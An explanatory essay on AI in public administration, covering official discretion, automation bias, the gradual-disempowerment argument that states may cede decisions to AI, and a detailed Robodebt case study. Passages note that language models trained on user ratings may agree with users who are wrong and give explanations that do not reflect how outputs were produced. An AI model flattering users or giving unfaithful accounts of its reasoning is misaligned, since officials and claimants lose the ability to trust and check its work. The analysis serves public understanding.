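# AI in public administration and the gradual shift of government decisions

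## How officials decide, and where a machine can enter

Public administration is the part of government that applies laws and budgets to particular people, for example by paying benefits, assessing tax returns, granting visas and issuing fines. Officials have used computers for some of this work since the 1960s. Courts, ministries, border agencies, armed forces and benefit offices are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data instead of following only rules that people wrote. Some researchers worry that people will lose influence over these institutions through many small transfers of tasks to AI, each reasonable on its own, a hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what an official's decision consists of and which parts a machine can take over. An ordinary benefit claim is a useful example because benefit offices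 automated early.

### One claim, from form to tribunal

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people whose long-term illness or disability makes daily tasks or getting around harder. The claimant fills in a form, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may ask her to have an assessment. She then receives a letter with the result. The letter gives the amount of any award and how long it will last, according to the government leaflet *Important things to know about our PIP decision*.

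The department calls the official behind the letter a decision maker. Under DWP guidance, this official gathers information, considers all the evidence and applies the law to the facts on behalf of the Secretary of State, the minister in charge. The guidance states that the decision maker "is not an independent officer".

The official first has to settle the facts. The form may describe constant pain while the assessor's report describes a person who walked in without trouble. Scotland runs its own version of the benefit, and Social Security Scotland's *Principles of Decision Making for Adult Disability Payment* tells case managers to accept as fact whatever the evidence shows to be more likely than not, and to work with the claimant to find more when there is too little evidence. Even this first step takes judgement, because the case manager has to decide whether there is enough evidence.

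Then the official interprets the rule. PIP uses "descriptors", short statements of how far a person can manage a task such as cooking or washing. Someone who can cook on good days but not on bad ones does not fit neatly under any of them. Once the official has picked the descriptors, the weekly amount follows almost mechanically, but the official still has to guess how the illness will develop to set the length of the award. Separately, somebody chooses which claims to check for error or fraud, because no office has the staff to check them all.

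If the claimant disagrees, she can ask the department to look again, which is called mandatory reconsideration. According to *Challenging a decision*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), she usually has one month to ask, or up to 13 months if she can explain the delay, and after the reconsideration she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal is independent of the department, so this is the first time someone who does not act for the minister judges the claim.

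A program can enter at any of these points.

### Discretion

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves an official to judge a particular case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the standard account, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the shortcuts they invent under pressure effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

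Lipsky observed that extensive rules still left welfare clerks with discretion, because the regulations were so voluminous and changed so often that clerks could only enforce them selectively. He thought discretion would last because many situations are too complicated for a script, and because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports the workers' self-regard and lets clients believe that the worker can help them.

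Officials can use discretion to do harm as well as good. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects by race with a rule that staff could offer applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Employees who wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants coached them on how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Doctors in American veterans' hospitals bent rules to treat patients. They were allowed to provide outpatient care only before an expected admission, so they listed outpatients as awaiting a bed. The housing employees and the doctors approached rules in much the same way, and a program that removed this flexibility would have stopped both.

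### From the caseworker to the designer

Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. By then, officials in the Dutch student-grant office had already moved some way towards doing so. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reconstructs the steps in that shift.

At first the grant officers knew many of their students and had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions. But automating one step requires standard inputs from the step before, so the office had to define categories, then standard methods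 of assessment, then standard forms. By the early 1980s the officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law spelled out the assessment in detail in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear as well.

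Bovens and Zouridis call the starting point a street-level bureaucracy, the middle stage a screen-level one and the end a system-level one. In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion has moved to the people who turn the statute into software. Somebody has to decide what a vague term means before a program can apply it, and that choice then binds every applicant. The designers of the student-grant system, for instance, had to translate the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Ministers and members of parliament approved the rule changes and the spending on computers, but they never explicitly debated whether the transformation as a whole was a good idea.

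The change brought gains. Decisions no longer depend, for example, on whether an official sees someone arrive by car. The same two scholars describe the system-level bureaucracy as the high point of legal, rational authority, but they criticize its rigidity, because the law now applies evenly to people whose circumstances its drafters never imagined. They limit their account to large offices that process routine cases under if-then rules, and leave out teaching, nursing and most policing.

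Discretion may not have moved entirely away from frontline staff. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) discusses later research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that frontline staff in such offices kept some freedom of interpretation and that the computer mainly hid it from their superiors. An official who cannot change the calculation can still choose what to type in. Ministers and senior managers also still have to approve what the software engineers propose. The choices with the widest effect now seem to belong to people who never meet a claimant, while frontline staff still make some smaller ones that their superiors don't see.

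### What different programs can explain

"AI" covers systems that have little in common from a claimant's point of view. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they allow officials, citizens and auditors to do. One of the biggest differences is how well their outputs can be explained.

A rules-based algorithm applies fixed rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. On the PIP claim, it could turn the chosen descriptors into a weekly amount. In principle, anyone can find out exactly which rule produced the result, but in practice this can be difficult. Zouridis and colleagues examined the rules-based Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax and found the decision rules "virtually untraceable". The software had been added to over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from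 the rest of the process.

A risk score ranks people by their estimated likelihood of fraud, error or threat, often using patterns learned from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight that auditors can read. If the county used a large neural network instead, even experts could not usefully read its learned logic and would have to approximate it by testing the system from outside. When the weights are readable, they still show only which factors raised a family's score, not whether anything is wrong in that family.

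Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that produce summaries, drafts and answers. When asked for their reasons, they give fluent explanations. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these explanations may not reflect what produced the output, and that their persuasiveness makes the problem worse. They give the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agencies usually use models trained by outside companies, so they cannot fully inspect how the models came to work as they do.

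An AI agent is typically a language model with access to other software that lets it carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to query public databases on its own. An agent handling a PIP claim might request a missing medical report, update the record and send the file onward. An explanation of how the claim was handled has to cover what the agent did, in what order and on whose authority. Nobody can give that explanation unless someone monitored or logged the agent's steps as they happened.

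### When support settles the outcome

An automated decision is a decision with legal or practical effect that a computer system makes without a person judging the individual case. With decision support, the system scores, summarises, drafts or recommends, and a person formally decides.

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for its operation. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, records the Department for Work and Pensions' position that it automated rules-based processing steps but left decisions to people. JUSTICE considered that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors, and that a lack of transparency made them hard to understand. It also wanted the department to automate some further steps, for claimants' benefit.

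The PIP claim shows why it may be hard to separate a step in a decision from the decision itself. Suppose a program reads the form and forty pages of medical letters, then writes a one-page summary with suggested descriptors, but leaves out the physiotherapist's letter about bad days. The official has a long queue, finds the summary coherent and agrees with it. On paper and in law, the official has decided the claim, but the program's omission determined the outcome.

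Support can also determine outcomes earlier, by selecting which files a person sees. In the Dutch systems, the computer decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. Fraud-risk rules selected the remaining tax returns for an official to review. However carefully that official judges them, he or she has no say over the returns that the rules let through.

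Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis report a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of the case and civil servants relied on it too heavily. On that basis, the middle stage, in which a person works at a screen, might be the worst of the three. But one old study of expert systems is weak evidence, and experiments on human review, in which a person checks a system's output before or after it takes effect, test the point more directly.

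The usual remedy is override, in which an official replaces a system's output with their own judgement. The official needs both the legal and the technical power to do so. Until 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that followed, the law no longer permitted the reduction, and the collection agency had no means of making one. Changing only the statute would have given an official the right to reduce the fine but no way to enter the reduction in the system.

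### Accountability, and why simple programs matter

For the person affected by a decision, accountability means being able to get reasons for it, have it changed, and hold a named person responsible.

Reasons matter because the claimant needs something specific to dispute, such as "The assessor found that you can cook unaided", rather than just a score of 17. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions.

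Software can make a decision hard to correct even after the claimant has won at a tribunal. Zouridis and colleagues found that when a Dutch agency withdrew a decision that its system had stored as a code, staff could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate. The original data may also have spread by then. The tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to calculate means-tested support, so one mistake can affect several decisions.

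The department's appeals guidance, *DMG* (2026), requires the department to name the decision makers and assessors when it responds to an appeal. If a computer makes the decision under section 2, the officer identified in law is instead the one responsible for the computer's operation, who may never have seen the claim. This may give barristers grounds for a challenge. The legal magazine Counsel argues that a lack of human oversight may amount to an unlawful fettering of discretion, which means that officials commit in advance to how they will decide when the law expects them to consider each case.

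Several of the best-known failures in this field involved no machine learning. State benefit systems in Florida, Texas and California went wrong mostly because programmers had coded the rules incorrectly, and Robodebt, the Australian scheme that pursued benefit recipients for debts many of them did not owe, used simple arithmetic. Treating these cases as evidence about neural networks would be the kind of overgeneralisation that Rystrøm and colleagues criticise, because a miscoded eligibility rule does not show how a language model will summarise a medical file.

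These failures are still relevant to AI, because much of the damage depended on the arrangements around the program: whether an official could override it, whether anyone could trace the rule, and how long a wrong result stood before someone with authority reviewed it. An agency that replaces its old software with a language model keeps those arrangements unless it deliberately changes them. It also loses the one advantage the old software had in principle, a written rule that a court could read and reject, as the Dutch court did in the case of the students' travel expenses.

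## The argument that three pressures shift decisions to AI

Dutch politicians approved the automation of the student-grant office one rule change and one computer budget at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could extend this kind of gradual shift to most of what governments do. The argument depends on ministers and officials following ordinary incentives, and on the state slowly ceasing to need the people it governs. It doesn't require an AI system that wants power or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

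### Why states serve people

People influence a state openly when they vote or respond to a consultation. They also influence it because it needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and needs most of them to obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it.

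The argument draws on the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A government that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to run its security services and has to worry about a coup.

AI could reduce a government's need for its citizens. If AI systems did much of a country's work, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages, and the government would have less reason to invest in its citizens' skills. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace some of the soldiers and police officers who can now refuse an order. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, until people needed an AI system to understand the rules they live under.

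Governments would adopt the systems anyway, because each of three pressures rewards adoption:

- **Administrative efficiency.** AI systems can process far more information than officials, work around the clock and may cost less in the long run.
- **Geopolitical competition.** A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI.
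- **Enhanced control.** Officials take bribes, build their own power bases and sometimes object on principle. AI systems, if their owners can control them, do none of this, and they also make surveillance easier.

The conclusion is that formal sovereignty can survive, with citizens still voting and ministers still signing decisions, while their choices have less and less effect on what the state does.

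Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, life may be good, with less crime, better services and continued elections, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens find the state hard to understand and harder to influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, the state no longer serves human interests at all. It treats people as a nuisance or a security risk, removes them from its processes, and leaves them struggling for basic freedom.

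Services are expected to be good under relative disempowerment, so satisfied claimants are not evidence against it. A benefit office that sends out thousands of wrong bills does serious harm, but that harm falls far short of absolute disempowerment.

The three pressures are easier to test today than the claim about what happens when a state stops needing its people. Governments are already buying AI systems, so researchers can look for the pressures at work. No country yet depends on taxes from AI, so the claim about the state and its people rests on analogy and reasoning.

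### How saving time can remove the way back

An invented office shows how the efficiency pressure could work. Its 90 staff decide 900 benefit claims a day. Each claim takes 45 minutes, so each person decides ten in a working day of seven and a half hours.

The office then buys a system that reads each file and drafts the decision. Checking a draft takes 15 minutes, so 30 people can handle the same 900 claims. The office lays off the other 60. Claimants wait no longer than before, and the finance ministry is pleased.

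A year later, somebody notices that the drafts often leave out evidence. A full review takes 45 minutes, so the office would need 90 people to fully review every claim again. It has 30 left and would have to hire 60. If those 30 start full reviews straight away, they can complete only 300 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 600 a day, reaching 12,000 after twenty working days. Even fully reviewing one claim in ten would add half an hour to each of 90 claims a day, or 45 hours of work, and require six more people.

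The law has not changed, and any of the 30 officials may still reject any draft. But the office no longer has the resources to reject drafts on a large scale, and many of the people who knew how to decide a claim from scratch have left. A United States official has already described human review as untenable after staff cuts.

The damage in this example comes from the decision to cut staff, which is separate from the decision to use AI. If the office had kept all 90 people, it would have had 450 hours a day to spend on difficult claims. The example also assumes that a 15-minute check is worse than 45 minutes of unaided work, which isn't always true. In the old Dutch study of expert systems, full software support improved the legal quality of decisions. But in the example, each post the office cuts makes it harder to go back to unaided work, whether or not the AI's drafts are any good.

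In practice the savings may be slow to arrive. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a tax department that adopted a fraud-detection model. The model correctly flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. Such delays give people time to object, but they may not last. Bullock and colleagues conclude that once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, "good governance would essentially demand widespread automation". An official who wanted to keep people on a task would then have to defend worse and more expensive decisions.

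### Competition reaches the ministries

States' reasons for competing over AI in ordinary administration are less familiar than their military reasons. *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) argues that debates about the AI race concentrate on chips, energy, talent and capital and neglect bureaucracy. A state needs capable offices to double its energy supply, to manage an economy that AI has disrupted, or to make defence decisions quickly. States that rebuild their administrations around AI can also export the result and so set standards that other governments adopt.

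McBride counts four contenders. The United States leads in AI models but has no clear vision for an AI-enabled bureaucracy. China has an effective digital government and already sells its smart-city technology abroad. The European Union has interoperable identity and data systems and a record of exporting its rules. India offers cheap open-source tools that many developing countries have adopted. In the scenario that worries McBride most, the American and European efforts fail and China builds the digital infrastructure for most of the world's governments. He expects the result to be more authoritarian but probably also "highly effective and efficient".

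McBride wants democracies to adopt AI faster, while Kulveit and colleagues fear its effects, but they describe much the same mechanism. If McBride is right, a ministry that wants to keep slow human review can expect to be told that it is weakening the country.

The argument is weakest on how strong competitive pressure is outside defence. McBride calls the transformation inevitable but doesn't estimate how much a faster benefit office adds to national power. A tax office that issues wrong bills quickly adds nothing to it. His account of Europe suggests that competition can reward safeguards, since the EU gained influence partly through regulation. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that caution only works if enough countries share it, because otherwise the strongest economies may end up in the states where people have the least say.

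### Whoever writes the draft

The control pressure depends on someone being able to control the AI systems, which is a large assumption. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to give a reason to doubt that a ruler who delegates reading and drafting stays in control.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. No single person could read everything the provinces sent, so the court created a Grand Secretariat, whose secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor approved the reply or wrote his own in red ink. He kept the final word, but approving a slip took a moment, while rejecting one meant working through the matter himself, so the secretaries' proposal usually became the decision.

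Tang emperors lost control in a different way. After a major rebellion, they needed to send military orders quickly, and the civil service was thorough but slow, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports reached the emperor first, which gave them considerable control over what he treated as urgent.

The best-known of Niu's stories comes from the Qin court, where the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that nobody corrected him.

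Niu finds a modern counterpart for each. A language model's draft is like the secretary's slip. A search system that picks which documents the model reads does the messengers' job, and the official never sees what it left out. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. The official's incentives make this worse, because an official who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong takes the full blame, while one who follows it can blame the system.

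Niu's history shows convincingly that a ruler can lose power to whoever prepares the papers, but not who gains that power when a program prepares them. The eunuchs and secretaries used their position to serve their own interests. A drafting system's defaults can shape thousands of outcomes without anyone gaining from it, or the gain may go to the people who configured the system.

Niu also runs a statistical test on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administrations absorb complaints before they become public, then governments that put more services online should see fewer publicly recorded AI failures. The data partly support this. After a country's online-service score rose, the country was less likely to have any incident in the AI Incident Database, which is compiled from media and other public reports. Where incidents did appear, the score had no clear link to their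 number per inhabitant.

This is weak evidence. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the version that is significant is based on six countries. The measure counts AI incidents of any kind, including ones that may have nothing to do with government. Niu accepts that the same pattern would appear if capable governments were simply safer, and that the public record is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

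Niu's argument is also in some tension with the control pressure. If AI systems obey their owners, rulers gain power over officials and citizens, but if power moves to whatever prepares the papers, rulers lose it too. Both could happen in the same government, for example if a president used AI to bypass reluctant civil servants and then came to depend on its summaries. Citizens lose influence either way, but the remedies differ, because limits on what a president may order do little about bad summaries.

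### Is AI money like oil money?

"Rentier states", which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens, provide a large body of evidence for the claim that states neglect people they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an illustration. When citizens aren't taxed, they take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army.

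*Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, takes the comparison further by asserting that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The analogy is interesting because a rentier government can keep people comfortable and still ignore them, which the paper's claim misses.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil does this at all. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption, though it also points to weaknesses in the literature. But Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed each country over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy.

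The published version of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) develops the objection that the earlier work mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. An oil state and a state without oil differ in many other ways, including their histories, and any of these might explain why one is a dictatorship. Comparing a country with its own past removes the differences between countries that stay constant over time.

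Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concede that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies used to take most of the oil profits, and in the 1970s governments of developing countries gained the power to capture them. Ross is defending his own earlier position, so this isn't an independent verdict, but the explanation accounts for both sets of results.

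If the explanation is right, AI revenue will change politics only once the government controls it. A country whose citizens use foreign-owned AI systems might lose wage tax revenue without gaining much from AI profits. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give Singapore as an example of dependence, since technology made up 17.7% of its economy in 2024. They suggest that firms could deter strict oversight by threatening to leave. They also list ways states can push back, such as fines, antitrust cases and control over electricity and chips. A government that failed to control these firms would be poor and weak, which is a different problem from a government that is rich and indifferent to its citizens.

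The oil research is also limited because much of it is about why dictatorships survive. There is less evidence on whether the government of an old democracy with independent courts and organised parties would stop listening to citizens once its income changed. On the other hand, oil states still need clerks, police officers and soldiers, and AI might replace some of them too, so the comparison with oil could understate the effect. On balance, the analogy makes it plausible that AI revenue would help existing autocrats, but for established democracies it is little more than a reason to watch the tax base.

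*Position* recommends that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, but they point out that people who live on state payments have lost their economic leverage over the state, which has gained leverage over them.

### Human offices already escape control

One objection is that the argument compares AI with an obedient bureaucracy that never existed. The frontline workers Lipsky described made policy regardless of what the legislature intended, and housing staff in Boston quietly defeated a desegregation rule. Niu's examples all involve human intermediaries who escaped their rulers' control. A program that applies the rule as written might give elected politicians more control than they have ever had.

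This seems right, though incomplete, and it means that any AI system should be compared with the actual office it replaces. AI even has an advantage in that comparison, because an auditor can run the same claim through a program twice, changing only the claimant's name, which nobody can do with a tired official.

But a clerk's bad habit affects only that clerk's cases, while a flaw in a shared drafting system can affect every case in the country on the same day. Officials also differ, so a claimant who meets a harsh one may get a kinder one on review. Perhaps more important to Kulveit and colleagues, officials come from the population they govern. The doctors who bent the rules in American veterans' hospitals did so because they cared about their patients. In this argument, such disobedience is a safeguard, though a minister trying to carry out an elected government's programme may reasonably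 see it as the problem.

### Leaders and citizens can use AI too

Niu's trap depends on checking taking a lot of effort, which AI could reduce. A minister might ask a second system, from a different supplier, to find what the first summary left out, and a claimant might use AI to prepare an appeal. Bullock and colleagues think consultations could take in the views of millions of people. They point to Community Notes on the social network X, where users attach corrections to posts. The algorithm, whose code anyone can inspect, favours notes supported by people of different political leanings.

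They also think better AI could be fairer than the crude automation it replaces. The American tax authority audits many low-income people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because its rules-based software can handle their simple returns. These audits disproportionately affect Black single mothers. A more capable system could take context into account and examine the complicated returns of the rich.

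Kulveit and colleagues accept some of this and propose AI delegates that would speak for people's interests, but they worry that reviewing AI decisions may itself come to depend on more AI. Being heard is also different from being able to insist on an outcome. Community Notes, for example, adds context to posts but doesn't decide anyone's benefit claim. If governments attend to citizens mainly because they need them, better tools for speaking up will help less as that need declines. The tools could help a lot if governments attend to citizens mainly because of elections and courts. The evidence on oil doesn't settle which is true.

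### Courts and voters do reverse bad systems

So far, people have kept the power to stop a harmful system. A Dutch court rejected the student-grant office's interpretation of the travel rules, Australia's Robodebt scheme led to a Royal Commission, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal led to a parliamentary inquiry.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) dismisses this hope as a "democracy fallacy", arguing that democracies have never really held economic power to account and won't manage it with AI. That is too sweeping, since the inquiries had consequences. Niu argues more carefully that both scandals developed in highly digitised states with little public attention, and that correction came only after harm had accumulated for a long time.

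One can measure how late a correction comes and what it restores. A court can strike down a decision or a whole system, but it cannot easily bring back the 60 people the office let go. If they are gone, the office will probably replace a bad system with another system.

### A state can also be too weak

Refusing AI carries its own risk. Bullock and colleagues build on the argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor". The corridor lies between the despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to crush society, and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. State and society have to grow stronger together to stay in the corridor.

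*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces countries along these two scales. Iran leaves the corridor for state dominance after 1979 and China after 1949, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo stays low on both scales throughout. These results largely repeat Acemoglu and Robinson's own classification, which a language model may well have learned from their book. Iran and China also left the corridor through revolutions rather than administrative drift.

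AI could make a state more despotic or weaker. It could make a state more despotic because it makes laws easier to enforce. Human drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police mostly let it go. Tesla's self-driving software made rolling stops too, and in 2022 the American road-safety regulator had the company recall it. Holding people to that standard would feel draconian, and many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them fully. AI could also weaken a state if companies and criminals use it to hide money or overwhelm an agency that still reads everything by hand.

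An agency that keeps all its people and declines all AI may lose authority to organisations that use it, so the useful question for a government is which powers people keep as it adopts AI. Bullock, writing for the American policy group ARI, proposes that algorithms explain their recommendations to an official who must formally approve high-stakes outcomes. Niu would say that the Ming emperors kept exactly this power of formal approval. Niu's alternatives include recording which documents a system retrieved but left out, and requiring a pause in which the official has to look at the evidence before approving.

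### What would count for or against

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes, how large a role AI plays in law, policymaking and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still work. The last matters most and is the hardest to measure. Complexity is a poor guide by itself, because in 1980 Lipsky was already describing welfare regulations too voluminous to enforce. Counting AI systems doesn't help much either. The United States government's inventory listed over 1,000 uses of AI, but Bullock and colleagues found that most condensed data or supported decisions, and none was an agent carrying out varied and complex tasks by itself.

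More specific observations would test each step:

| Step | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| States serve people because they need them | Services or rights shrink after a government comes to rely less on wage taxes | Revenue shifts towards AI profits, and services and rights hold up |
| Efficiency removes the way back | An agency cuts staff, then says it has too few people to restore review | An agency keeps its staff for hard cases, or returns to manual work after errors |
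| Competition speeds adoption | Internal papers give a rival state as the reason for shortening review | Rivalry appears in speeches, while purchases follow cost |
| Leaders want control | Leaders choose systems that officials cannot overrule | Leaders pay extra for systems with a working override |
| Drafts decide outcomes | Officials who see only the file often reach a different result from those who see the draft | Both groups agree, or officials reliably catch errors planted in drafts |

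The last row needs an experiment because ordinary records are ambiguous. If officials accept 98% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading them. An agency could find out which by giving a random sample of files to officials who haven't seen the drafts and comparing the results. In the invented office, testing one claim in a hundred this way would mean nine claims a day at 45 minutes each, which is less than one person's working day.

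## The Robodebt scheme in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to reclaim social security payments it believed it had overpaid. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

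Robodebt is one of the best-documented cases of a government removing officials from a decision in order to save money, because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made thousands of internal documents public. A royal commission is Australia's highest form of public inquiry.

### What staff used to check

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while employers reported pay to the tax office, often as one total for the year. The department had compared the two sets of records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), published on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the commission's overview of what staff did when the records disagreed. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies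 and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records before the department decided whether to raise a debt.

Robodebt replaced most of this with steps that could run without an officer:

1. A program compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had declared.
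2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year, or 26 fortnights.
4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the program treated the difference as an overpayment. The department then raised a debt and collected it from current benefits, from tax refunds or through debt collectors.

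Answering the letter could cost people as much as ignoring it. Some people logged on and confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the department would then average it and bill them.

### A simplified example

This example uses invented figures and leaves out most of the real benefit rules. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. They then lose the job, and for the next 13 fortnights they earn nothing and receive a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Their pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The first A$150 of fortnightly income does not affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

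| For each fortnight on benefit | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income above A$150 | A$0 | A$850 |
| Benefit withdrawn | A$0 | A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,525** |

This person owes nothing and gets a bill for A$5,525. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,077.50.

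Averaging could also undercharge someone who had cheated. Suppose a second person earned the same wages but hid them, drew the benefit while working, and claimed nothing once the job ended. At A$2,000 a fortnight they were entitled to no benefit, so they owe 13 payments of A$550, or A$7,150. Averaging gives them the same bill as the honest claimant, A$5,525. Someone who has only the yearly total cannot tell the two apart, which is why compliance officers used to ask employers for the details.

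The Social Security Act required the department to use actual fortnightly income, because the benefit exists to support people in the fortnights when they earn little. Averaging treated them as though they earned the same amount every fortnight.

### The recipient has to disprove the debt

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to find evidence that they did not owe money, for jobs they had held up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and others would not help. People who had moved house might never see the letter, and some first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

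Only about 40% of people made contact in the department's 2015 pilots, according to the overview that barnoldlaw reproduces, so the department had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

In principle, an official could still correct a debt if the recipient produced payslips, but staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and the department told compliance officers to send callers online too. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so a recipient who suspected a mistake had little information with which to dispute it.

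### The savings and the missing legal advice

The government had promised to reduce public debt. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and was later prime minister, had called himself a "welfare cop". Officials in Human Services proposed to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, this would have taken about 43 years. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

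Two of the three pressures on governments to automate are therefore well documented in this case. Administrative efficiency made the plan attractive, and the wish for control gave it political support, although ministers wanted to control people on benefits rather than disobedient officials. The third pressure, competition with other countries, does not appear in the commission's overview.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefit policy. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. Morrison was told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation, and he agreed that officials should develop it further. By 3 March officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging or any legal risk. In it they claimed that the scheme needed no legislation and that the way the department assessed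 income would not change. New legislation would have changed the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the commission thought that parliament and the public would certainly have opposed it.

The Cabinet paper did not reveal that the scheme's central step was averaging. The Royal Commission found that Morrison nevertheless knew the proposal involved averaging, and allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared him of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

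### How the scheme survived until 2019

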